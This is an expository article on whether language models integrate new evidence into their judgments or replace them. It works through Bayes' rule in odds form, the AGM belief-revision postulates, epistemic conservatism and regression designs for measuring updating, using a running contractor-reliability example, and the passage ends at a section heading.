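# Do language models integrate new evidence into a judgment or replace the judgment wholesale?

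## What it means to integrate evidence or to replace a judgment

Belief updating means changing a judgment in response to new evidence. Language models have to do this whenever someone asks for an assessment and then supplies more information. Suppose a homeowner shows a model several references for a building contractor and asks how likely the contractor is to be reliable. The model answers 80%. The homeowner then pastes in a complaint from a former customer. If such a complaint is twice as likely for an unreliable contractor as for a reliable one, the model's answer should fall to 67%.

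A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, here the claim that the contractor is reliable. The credence before the complaint, 80%, is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the complaint, it is 1/2. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should leave the credence unchanged.

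Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that connects these quantities, is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the theorem comes to one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

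It follows from dividing P(claim given evidence) = P(evidence given claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence) by the same equation for the claim's negation. P(evidence) cancels, so we don't need to know how common such complaints are overall. For the contractor, 4 × 1/2 = 2, and odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. Counting contractors gives the same result. Suppose 80 of 100 contractors with references like his are reliable. If 10% of the reliable ones and 20% of the others get such complaints, that is 8 reliable contractors and 4 unreliable ones, and 8 out of 12 is 67%.

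Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the log-odds scale for grasping how strong a piece of evidence is. On that scale the contractor starts at 1.386, and the complaint subtracts 0.693, leaving him at 0.693. The complaint would subtract the same amount from any starting point. But it lowers the probability by 13 percentage points from 80%, 17 from 50% and fewer than 5 from 95%, so the change in percentage points is a poor guide to whether a model has given the evidence the right weight.

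A model can also mishandle the complaint in two simple ways. It can leave the answer at 80%, or it can judge the contractor from the complaint alone, starting at even odds and halving them to 1 to 2, which is 33%. This second error is replacement, because the result depends only on the newest input. A model that integrates evidence would need three independent complaints of this strength to go from 80% to 33%.

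| Credence before the complaint | After it, by Bayes' rule | After it, by replacement | With no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 33% | 95% |

Assuming that a replacing model starts from even odds is a simplification. It might instead start from a general estimate of how reliable contractors are, but its answer would still be the same in every row. In the top row, replacement moves the judgment in the wrong direction, because the model's low estimate of the contractor rises after it reads a complaint about him. In the second row, where the prior is even, replacement and Bayes' rule give the same answer, so a test that starts from an even prior cannot distinguish them.

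### Why the size of a change settles little

The size of a change doesn't show whether a model has integrated new evidence or replaced its judgment. Suppose that instead of the complaint, the homeowner finds a court ruling that the contractor took deposits and never started work, and that such a ruling is a hundred times as likely for an unreliable contractor. Odds of 4 to 1 that the contractor is reliable become 1 to 25, so the probability should fall 76 points, from 80% to 4%. The old judgment still affects the result, because a model that had started at 95% would end at 16%.

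The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the point with the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending of starlight that Einstein's theory of general relativity entails. For someone who had been confident that no such bending would appear, most of the old credence collapses and the rest scales up dramatically. The ratios between the possibilities that the evidence leaves open stay the same. Suppose the model judged the contractor 80% likely to be reliable, 15% likely to be careless and 5% likely to be dishonest, and a document then ruled out "reliable". The model should abandon its main judgment but keep the three-to-one ratio between the other two, which makes the new probabilities 75% careless and 25% dishonest.

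A model can also replace its judgment when its answer changes little or not at all. Suppose it has given the contractor an 80% chance of being reliable, and the homeowner pastes in a letter of praise that is four times as likely for a reliable contractor as for an unreliable one. A model that judges the letter alone, starting from even odds, arrives at 80% again and looks steady. Under Bayes' rule, combining the letter with the earlier estimate gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A model that lowered its answer by three points whenever a user pasted in anything would also look measured, but it wouldn't be responding to the evidence.

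A single pair of judgments, one before and one after new evidence, is weak evidence of whether a model integrated the new information or replaced its judgment. Experimenters have to vary the old judgment while holding the new evidence fixed, then vary the evidence while holding the old judgment fixed. Many cases will fall between pure integration and pure replacement, so researchers fit one weight to the prior judgment and another to the new evidence.

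### Verdicts, probabilities and written assessments

The contractor example asks for a probability, but people often want a verdict on whether to hire him. Belief revision logic, the formal theory of how a set of accepted sentences should change, also deals in all-or-nothing judgments. A verdict shows little of how the probability changed. If the homeowner would hire anyone above 60%, the correct verdict is "hire" both before and after the complaint, so a model that ignored the complaint gives the same output as one that weighed it perfectly. If the threshold is 75%, the correct update changes the verdict, and an observer who sees only that change may suspect that the model replaced its judgment.

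A correct verdict can hide a badly wrong probability. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open-weight models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, a run of flips from a biased coin and recorded their probability of heads after each flip. The models usually moved in the direction the flips implied, but the smaller ones stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 while the Bayesian reference stayed well short of both. Scoring only which way the models thought the coin was biased would have marked many of these answers correct.

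A probability is more informative, but when the thing being judged is a rate, it omits how much evidence the judgment rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that would count for as much as the belief does. An ideal observer who starts with no leaning about a coin and has seen k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so does twenty in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second only to 51%. The same holds for "he finishes on time in 80% of his jobs", which might rest on five jobs or on five hundred. But for the plain claim "he is reliable", Bayes' rule uses nothing from the past except the prior odds, if the new complaint is independent of the old references.

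A judgment can also be a written assessment made of many claims. The homeowner's model may have written that the contractor has a valid licence, charges fair prices, carries insurance and finishes on time. A complaint about a three-month delay bears heavily on the last claim and hardly at all on the licence. To integrate the complaint, the model must work out which claims it affects, change those by the right amount, and keep the rest. A model that replaces the assessment writes a new one around the complaint and leaves out earlier claims that still hold. Someone who reads only the new version can easily miss the omission.

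Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this sort of damage in five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each research question came with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover. After a first draft, a simulated user asked for one missing point or a change of format, and the researchers counted how many points from the first draft got worse in the second. The agents made over 90% of the requested edits but damaged 16–28% of the content they had already covered. Even requests about format alone, which should not have affected the substance, lowered coverage in every agent. The agents date from 2025, and a request for an edit is not evidence about the world, so the study tests whether agents preserve content more than how they revise beliefs. But integrating evidence into a written assessment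 requires both making the needed change, which the agents nearly always did, and preserving the rest.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A person who forms an opinion on Monday and reads a complaint on Tuesday remembers the opinion. In a conversation, a language model instead reads its earlier reply as part of the text for the next turn, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *conversation state* also describes its requests as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input each time.

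The 80% estimate is therefore text in the transcript, after the references and before the complaint. Nothing in this arrangement forces the model to treat the estimate as its prior. The model may not even have written it, since Anthropic lets developers insert replies that Claude never wrote.

The reasons behind the 80% may be missing as well. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and whether that reasoning is still available at the next turn depends on the system. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a conversation in which questions and answers carry over but the reasoning does not, though some newer models can keep it. Anthropic's newer models also keep it, under conditions described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If a developer edits an earlier message, or passes the conversation to a model that cannot read the first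 one's reasoning, the model that answers next may see the 80% without the reasoning behind it.

A model can reread all the evidence and still update correctly. Multiplying all the likelihood ratios again from the beginning gives the same posterior as updating the previous one, so an ideal reader of the transcript would answer 67% either way. It would also answer 67% in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains the evidence but none of the model's earlier answers. Samanta and colleagues compared the two formats on coin flips and found that the smaller models could follow visibly different paths, but the gap shrank as models grew.

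A model can count the same evidence twice because the transcript contains both the references and the 80% that the model derived from them. If the references took the model from even odds to 4 to 1, and it then counts its own "80%" as a further reason of equal strength, its odds rise to 16 to 1. Even after the complaint halves those odds to 8 to 1, the model is 89% confident in the contractor, up from 80% before it read the complaint.

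Li and colleagues give the most direct evidence on what a model carries from one point in a text to the next. They proposed that models keep no running count of the evidence behind an answer and instead recover its weight by looking back at the text. To test this, they had one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, process a record of 64 coin tosses, then hid the first 48 from everything that followed the record. A running total could have survived in the last 16 tosses, because the model had processed them with the earlier ones in view. It mostly did not, since the belief kept 34% of its content and 29% of its weight, not much more than the quarter of the record still visible.

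The weight a model gives old evidence depends more than it should on how that evidence is presented. Across nine open-weight models of up to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses counted for as much as 20 to 53 new observations when the model saw them written out, and 9 to 151 when it saw only the totals. Larger models did no better. When three of the models reasoned in text before answering, writing out the counts as they did so, the 64 tosses counted for 58 to 67 in either form. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came out near 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals between 55% and 73% of the weight it gave the full record. Judging a coin is much simpler than judging a contractor, but the result suggests that a model integrates best when the old evidence, and how much of it there was, is explicitly in front of it.

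### Who depends on the answer

Readers usually assume that a model's updated estimate reflects all the evidence it has seen. If the model replaces its earlier judgment, the estimate reflects only the last document, and whoever supplies that document decides the answer. If the model doesn't update at all, the estimate leaves out the new evidence. Readers can't distinguish either case from a proper update by looking at the number.

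Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models use successive snapshots of intensive-care patients to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within a day. When their main model, the small Qwen3-8B, also saw its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of the later snapshots and shrank in 30%. Its forecasts were barely better than chance even without that estimate, so this result is weak evidence about how accurate a strong model's estimates would be. In a more convincing experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate that they gave the model, from 10% to 90%. The new estimate rose by 26 percentage points, and a doctor who saw only that estimate could not have known why.

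## What belief revision theory says about keeping old beliefs

Bayes' rule is undefined for an agent who was certain of something and then learns that it is false, because the rule divides by the probability of the new evidence, which was zero. People and models get into this position whenever they treat a claim as settled. Suppose the homeowner's model has written, without hedging, that the contractor is licensed, punctual and within budget, and the licensing board's register then shows that he has no licence. The model has to drop the claim that he is licensed, and belief revision logic deals with how much of the rest it should keep.

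Most belief revision theory builds on the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) still places it at the core of the subject.

### The AGM postulates

AGM represents what an agent accepts as a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. Formally, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. An agent who accepts "licensed" therefore also accepts "licensed or bankrupt". Nobody works out all these consequences, and the philosopher Isaac Levi took the belief set to be what a person is committed to believing. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact revision is also intractable in the worst case. The theory is therefore more useful as a standard than as a procedure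 for long documents.

The model has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, and enough else that p no longer follows, without adding its negation. (*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies a related case in language models, where someone withdraws the evidence for a belief.)
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

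The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept that the contractor is unlicensed, the agent first stops believing that he is licensed and then adds the belief that he is not.

Expansion has only one possible result, but an agent can usually contract or revise its beliefs in many ways. AGM sets eight postulates that every rational revision should satisfy, but it doesn't specify which of the possible results is the right one.

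| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the news |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the news imply together |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If the news is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all |
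| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Consistent news never leads to a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the news makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning two things at once yields nothing that revising by one and adding the other would not |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If the second thing is consistent with the result of learning the first, learning both at once yields everything the two steps would |

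When new information contradicts nothing the agent believes, Inclusion and Vacuity together require the agent to add it and keep every existing belief. If the homeowner mentions that the contractor has bought a new van, all three claims should stay. A model that rewrites its assessment around the van and loses one of them violates Vacuity.

Success is the most disputed of the eight postulates, because it requires the agent to accept any new information. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a short novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together, but she will probably not accept after one trial that weight makes no difference. Similarly, an anonymous comment that the contractor is unlicensed deserves less trust than the board's register.

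Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a rule with three responses. If the new input is highly credible, the agent revises as usual. If it is somewhat credible, the agent gives up "licensed" without accepting "unlicensed". If it is not credible, the agent changes nothing. These three levels are coarser than a likelihood ratio, but the agent no longer accepts the newest input automatically.

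### Revision as a move to the nearest worlds

In 1988 Adam Grove represented the postulates geometrically, using possible worlds. A possible world makes every claim either true or false. With three claims there are eight possible worlds, and the model's belief set fits only the one in which the contractor is licensed, punctual and within budget. Grove surrounded the worlds that fit the belief set with nested spheres, so that worlds further out are less plausible to the agent. To revise by p, the agent takes the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true, and accepts whatever holds in all the worlds in that sphere where p is true. Grove proved that the rules satisfying all eight postulates are exactly those that some system of spheres generates. The result of a revision therefore depends on how the agent ranks the worlds it had ruled out.

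Two ways of ranking possible worlds give very different results. Dalal's method, described in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025), ranks each world by how many basic facts would have to change to reach it from the belief set. Full meet revision ranks all worlds outside the belief set equally.

| World where the contractor is unlicensed | Facts changed | Nearest by Dalal's method? | Nearest by full meet revision? |
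|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual, within budget | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Punctual, over budget | 2 | No | Yes |
| Late, within budget | 2 | No | Yes |
| Late, over budget | 3 | No | Yes |

By Dalal's method the agent now believes that the contractor is unlicensed, punctual and within budget. Under full meet revision the four worlds tie, and the missing licence is all they have in common, so the agent no longer has any opinion on punctuality or budget. As a rule, full meet revision reads:

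K * p = Cn(p) if K contains ¬p, and K * p = K + p otherwise.

This rule replaces the old beliefs wholesale whenever the news contradicts one of them, yet it satisfies all eight postulates. Closure, Success and Extensionality hold in both branches of the rule. Consistency holds because Cn(p) is consistent if p is, and the rule uses K + p only when K does not contain ¬p. Inclusion holds because Cn(p) is part of K + p. Vacuity applies only when the news contradicts no old belief, and in that case the rule keeps them all.

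To check the last two postulates, suppose first that p contradicts K. Then "p and q" also contradicts K, so revising by it gives Cn(p ∧ q). Revising by p gives Cn(p), and adding q to that gives the same set. Now suppose that p is consistent with K. Revising by p and then adding q gives K + (p ∧ q). Revising by "p and q" gives the same set unless q contradicts K + p, in which case it gives the smaller set Cn(p ∧ q). Superexpansion allows the smaller set, and Subexpansion makes an exception for this case.

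So AGM forbids wholesale replacement when the news is consistent with what the agent believes and permits it when the news contradicts any of it. This is odd, because in an assessment of forty claims, correcting one wrong date would allow the model to discard the other thirty-nine. Under Bayes' rule, the prior still ranks the possibilities the news leaves open, as it did with "careless" and "dishonest", but an agent that uses full meet revision has no such ranking.

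### What AGM needs in addition

In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a relevance condition that rules out this kind of loss. It divides the basic claims into groups so that the belief set amounts to separate beliefs about each group. New information about one group should then not change the beliefs about the others. Every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind, and in the example it puts each claim in its own group. Under the condition, learning "not licensed" cannot change the beliefs about punctuality or budget, so full meet revision fails it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proofs that the AGM postulates are compatible with such requirements.

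However, a belief set doesn't always show which claims are relevant to each other. Suppose the model had no direct evidence that the contractor is punctual and inferred it from his licence. Its starting beliefs would then be "licensed" and "if licensed, then punctual". Those two sentences have the same consequences as "licensed" and "punctual", so the belief set is the same as before and Parikh's condition still protects "punctual", even though the only support for that claim has gone.

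Belief bases deal with this by listing only the beliefs the agent holds independently. If the base contains "licensed", "if licensed, then punctual" and "within budget", and the agent replaces "licensed" with its negation, "punctual" no longer follows. A model's written assessment is also a finite list, often with reasons attached, so belief bases describe it better than belief sets do. Belief bases also complicate any test of a model, because an observer who sees it drop "punctual" can't conclude that it should have kept the claim without knowing what the claim was based on.

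Repeated revision is another gap. As Friedman and Halpern note, Grove's theorem assigns a ranking to each belief set but requires no connection between the ranking before a revision and the one after it. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates to connect them:

- If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. More specific news makes the earlier, vaguer news redundant.
- If q contradicts p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Later news that contradicts earlier news cancels it.
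- If K * q contains p, then (K * p) * q contains p. If the agent would believe p after learning q, having learned p first must not change that.
- If K * q does not contain ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not contain ¬p. If learning q would not make the agent reject p, having learned p first must not make it do so.

In Grove's ranking of possible worlds by plausibility, learning p must not change the order among the worlds where p is true or the order among the worlds where p is false. It also must not lower any world where p is true relative to a world where p is false.

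Suppose the register entry belonged to another man of the same name, and the board confirms that this contractor does have a licence. The cancellation postulate requires the agent to end up with all three original claims, because revising the original belief set by "licensed" would have changed nothing. Dalal's method restores all three. Full meet revision leaves only "not licensed" after the first message and only "licensed" after the second, so the agent loses its beliefs about punctuality and budget although nobody questioned either. Full meet revision therefore violates the cancellation postulate, even though it satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

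The cancellation postulate also has awkward consequences. Suppose a single message says that a contractor has neither a licence nor insurance, and the board then confirms that he has a licence but says nothing about his insurance. This contradicts the message as a whole, so the agent must proceed as if the message had never arrived. If it thought he was insured before the message, it must think so again, although nothing has corrected that part of the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes opinion on proposals in this area as widely divided.

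### Rott's case against minimal change

Writers on belief revision usually present AGM as a theory of minimal change, and Aravanis calls this the core idea behind the postulates. Rott rejects that description in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*. He disputes two maxims often repeated in the literature: that an agent should change its old beliefs as little as possible, and that, given a choice, it should give up the beliefs it holds least firmly.

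Rott proved a result that counts against the maxim of least change. Suppose one revision is closer to the old beliefs than another only if the sentences on which it disagrees with them are a proper subset of those on which the other does. Then, when the news contradicts the old beliefs, no successful revision is closer to them than another. In the contractor example, Dalal's method keeps two claims that full meet revision discards, but it is not closer in this sense, because keeping "punctual" also creates a new belief, "unlicensed but punctual", which full meet revision avoids.

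Counting the sentences that change doesn't identify the smallest revision either. Three basic claims yield 256 logically distinct sentences, of which the model originally accepted 128. Dalal's method drops 64 and adds 64, while full meet revision drops 120 and adds 8. Both change 128 in total, as does every other consistent revision that accepts the news. The rule to change "as little as possible" therefore can't favor any of these revisions until someone decides which sentences to count. Dalal's choice to count basic claims is sensible here, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

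The maxim about firmly held beliefs fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent is surer that the contractor is licensed than that he is punctual. It then holds "if he is punctual, he is licensed" more firmly than "he is punctual", because the conditional follows from "he is licensed". When the agent learns from the register that he has no licence, it can't keep both "he is punctual" and the conditional. If it finds an unlicensed but punctual contractor more plausible than an unlicensed and late one, then under AGM's standard constructions it keeps "he is punctual" and drops the conditional, even though it held the conditional more firmly. This is reasonable, since the agent held the conditional firmly only because it was sure of the licence.

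Rott also considers several defences of minimal change. One appeals to AGM's postulate of Recovery for contraction, under which an agent that gives up a sentence and then adds it back regains everything it lost. Full meet contraction satisfies Recovery. When the agent gives up "licensed" by this method, it keeps only "if he is licensed, he is punctual and within budget" and what follows from that. If the agent then adds "licensed" back, it regains the other two claims. If it instead adds "not licensed", as the Levi identity requires, the conditional can't restore those claims and both are lost.

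Another defence assumes that the agent ranks possible worlds and should change the ranking as little as possible. This can make the agent lose information it recently learned. For example, an agent with no initial beliefs learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. It ends with no view on whether Fred is red. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow this loss. Lexicographic revision, which also satisfies them, avoids it by moving every world where the new information is true ahead of every world where it is false.

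Strict conservatism can also get in the way of learning. Aravanis cites work by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets in which lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, find the truth whenever any learning method could, while minimal revision cannot always do so. Rott takes no position on whether people should be conservative, but his proofs show that AGM does not require them to be when new information contradicts their beliefs. Anyone who thinks a model should keep the rest of its assessment in that situation needs an argument other than AGM.

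### Whether holding a belief is a reason to keep it

Epistemic conservatism is the philosophical view that holding a belief gives some reason to keep it. It differs from conservatism in updating, which is the tendency to change beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. W. V. Quine held that a revision should leave the whole system of beliefs simple and preserve as many earlier beliefs as possible. Gilbert Harman held that people may go on accepting something unless they have a special reason to stop.

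Harman argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, that people should keep a belief by default until something counts against it. His reason is that people rarely remember how they learned what they know. If they could keep only the beliefs whose grounds they could still give, they would have to abandon many that seem reasonable.

David Christensen objected to conservatism on the grounds that merely holding a belief is no evidence for it. Suppose he flips a coin, it lands out of sight, and he decides to believe that it came up tails. He has no special reason to drop the belief, but keeping it would be absurd. He also believes that India has more people than the United States, though he can't remember where he learned it. That belief is reasonable, and he explains the difference not by conservatism but by other things he believes, such as that he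 learned it from a reliable source and that nobody has ever contradicted him.

Hamid Vahid replied that neither case involves forgotten evidence. There was never any evidence for the coin belief, and in the India case Christensen still has good evidence and has forgotten only which source it came from. The reply weakens Christensen's comparison but gives Harman little support. Vahid explains forgotten evidence without appealing to conservatism, suggesting that a belief formed on good grounds may stay justified after the believer can no longer show why.

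Lawrence Sklar defended a narrower view, that people may keep a hypothesis when they discover a rival that explains the evidence equally well. But discovering such a rival suggests that they may have misjudged the evidence, and each further rival makes this more likely. Marc Moffett answered that equally good rivals are so common that people who gave up a belief whenever they found one would end up neutral about much of what they think.

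How much weight a language model should give its earlier judgment depends largely on whether the evidence is still in the conversation. If the contractor's references are there, nothing has been forgotten, and Harman's argument gives the model no reason to treat its earlier 80% as extra support. The argument is stronger when a summary has replaced the documents. Even then, the 80% deserves weight for the reason Christensen gives, which is that a competent judge probably derived it from real references. An 80% that a developer inserted without any evidence would be much like the belief about the coin. *Epistemic Conservatism and Bare Beliefs* proposes testing conservatism on beliefs of this sort, without memory or context, and lists Bayesianism among the approaches that seem to rely on conservatism. Bayes' rule gives the prior full weight but does not specify where a prior should come from.

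### Tests on language models

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 language models on Belief-R, a dataset in which new premises sometimes, but not always, call for withdrawing an earlier conclusion. The idea comes from how people suppress inferences they have already made. Suppose someone says that a contractor can start on Monday if he has a licence, and that he has one. It follows that he can start on Monday. The speaker then adds that he can start on Monday if the council grants a permit. Most listeners would now hesitate, because the remark suggests that he needs the permit too.

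The models generally struggled to revise when they should have, and those that were good at revising often did worse when no change was needed. A model that simply revised more often would show this trade-off, even if it were no better at recognising when to revise. For example, a model that dropped its conclusion 70% of the time, regardless of the new premise, would be right in 70% of the cases that call for revision and 30% of those that don't. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests models on a similar task over long interactions, and adds information they should ignore.

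Belief-R is a test of everyday reasoning, and a model can fail it while obeying AGM. Taken literally, the sentence about the permit contradicts nothing, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep believing that work can start on Monday. People withdraw the conclusion because they take "if he has a licence, he can start" as a rule with exceptions, and AGM's classical logic has no such rules. The models tested are at least two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

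*AGM-Bench* tests the postulates directly, in 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning that they usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and a further requirement that the benchmark calls Preservation.

In the classical literature, Preservation is the principle that new information consistent with the old beliefs removes none of them. It follows from Vacuity and is not itself one of the eight AGM postulates. *AGM-Bench* lists Preservation separately from Vacuity and describes it as the stability of unrelated beliefs, which is closer to Parikh's relevance condition. If new information contradicts an old belief, a model that also drops unrelated beliefs violates the relevance condition but not the AGM postulates.

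The violations of Inclusion point to a different error. Contradictory news can't lead to a violation, because K + p then contains every sentence, including any belief the model could add. If the benchmark applies the postulate as AGM states it, the models must have added beliefs that didn't follow from the old beliefs and the news together. For example, a model makes this mistake if it is told about the contractor's new van and concludes that he will raise his prices.

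Under repeated revision, the models kept information that later messages had retracted, and they also gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not logically affect. Wholesale replacement would explain only the second failure. A model that followed full meet revision would lose unrelated beliefs, but it would never keep a retracted one or violate Inclusion.

Models trained to reason before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. This suggests that one revision isn't enough to judge how well a model updates. Both named models were released in January 2025, and current models may behave differently.

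## How proportional updating is measured

The economist David Grether published the standard equation for estimating the weights of the old judgment and the new evidence in 1980, for experiments on people. It is Bayes' rule in log-odds, with a weight on each term and a constant:

posterior log-odds = c + a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The prior weight is a and the evidence weight is b. The constant c measures any general bias, such as a tendency to rate contractors lower whatever the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1 and the constant is 0. Under replacement, a is 0 and c is the log-odds of the model's starting default, which is 0 for even odds. If b is below 1, the model gives the evidence too little weight, which is called conservatism. If a is above 1, the model moves further towards the view it already held.

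### Replacement or overreaction?

Suppose the homeowner's model drops from 80% to 33% after the complaint, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. A model that replaced its prior would end at 33%, but so would one that kept its prior in full and treated the complaint as three independent complaints. With the constant at 0, the result fits every pair of weights, a on the prior and b on the evidence, for which b = 2a + 1. Repeating the same question wouldn't distinguish these pairs, because they all give the same answer to it.

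They come apart when the prior changes:

| Rule | a | b | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Overreaction | 1 | 3 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| Half of the prior, double the evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 11% | 20% | 33% |

From a prior of 20%, replacement predicts 33% and overreaction predicts 3%. The last rule gives the correct answer, 11%, because halving the prior's weight raises the estimate by as much as doubling the evidence's weight lowers it. A model that follows this rule would therefore appear to update perfectly if it were tested only on this case.

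A prior of 50% can't be used to measure a, because a multiplies the prior's log-odds, which are 0. It is still useful for measuring b, because the answer then depends only on the evidence (and the constant). To measure a, the tester has to give the model the same evidence starting from at least two different priors and see how much of the gap between them remains. On the log-odds scale, 20% and 80% are 2.77 apart. After the complaint, a Bayesian's answers are 11% and 67%, which are still 2.77 apart. A model that replaces its judgment gives the same answer from both priors, and the last rule in the table leaves half the gap.

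The evidence has to vary too. For example, a letter of praise with a likelihood ratio of 2 would show whether a model lowers its estimate no matter what the user pastes in. Pairing each of two priors with each of two pieces of evidence gives four answers. The equation has only three unknowns, so the fourth answer tests whether it fits. It wouldn't fit a model that gives weight to complaints only when its prior estimate of the contractor is already low.

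Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, tested 118 people with a larger design of this sort. Each person saw grids of 100 squares, in which white squares stood for successful projects, and estimated the probability that a randomly chosen project was a success. The share of white squares ran from 20% to 90%, apart from a simple check with none. A computer test then reported success or failure, and the person updated their estimate. The test was right 60% of the time for some people and 80% for others, so a report of success had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 4. When a grid appeared for only a quarter of a second, people put less weight on the prior and more on the test than when they had time to count the squares.

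People who only glimpse a grid also report their priors with some error, and random error in the measured priors makes the estimated prior weight, a, too small. If the error increases the variance of the measured priors by a quarter, a perfect Bayesian appears to have a prior weight of 0.8 instead of 1, as if the old judgment were partly lost. Chan and colleagues corrected for this by using the true share of white squares as an instrument, so they estimated a only from the part of the reported priors that the true share predicts. Someone testing a language model can assign priors at random and use those as the instrument.

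In their study of intensive-care patients, Zeng and Zhang varied both the earlier risk estimate and the evidence. To test the effect of the evidence, they held the earlier estimate fixed and made the patient's breathing measurements worse by three different amounts. The model's risk estimate rose by 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, so it clearly responded to the strength of the evidence. But nobody knows the likelihood ratio of such a change in a real patient, so we can't calculate b from this experiment. The right target for a isn't 1 here either, because current measurements supersede much of the information behind the earlier estimate.

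A tester can avoid the problem of unknown likelihood ratios by stating all the probabilities in the prompt, but this turns the test into arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein-classification problems, along with the prior and the full distributions behind every measurement. Models that answered without reasoning first were far from the correct posterior. Recent models that reasoned came close to it in the simpler version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once it could run code, matched it closely even in a version with no exact formula. A model that does well on this test can apply Bayes' rule to stated probabilities, but it may still misjudge the strength of evidence that comes without them, such as a complaint about a contractor.

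When the judgment is about a rate, one update can be enough to tell replacement from overreaction if the tester asks for both the model's best guess and how certain it is. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) builds a test for people on this idea in *Belief Bias Identification*. Suppose someone thinks the contractor finishes about half his jobs on time, with uncertainty described by a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 5. They then learn that he finished 8 of 10 further jobs on time. A Bayesian's best estimate becomes 65%. Someone who ignores the prior reaches 75%, and so does someone who keeps the prior but counts each new job five times. However, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points for the first person and less than 6 for the second.

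Omitting one bias from the equation can also make another look larger. In Gonzalez-Fernandez's laboratory experiment, participants as a group seemed to neglect the prior and overweight the evidence. When he accounted for more biases, such as expecting streaks to continue, only the neglect of the prior remained at the group level.

### Comparing an update with the model's own probabilities

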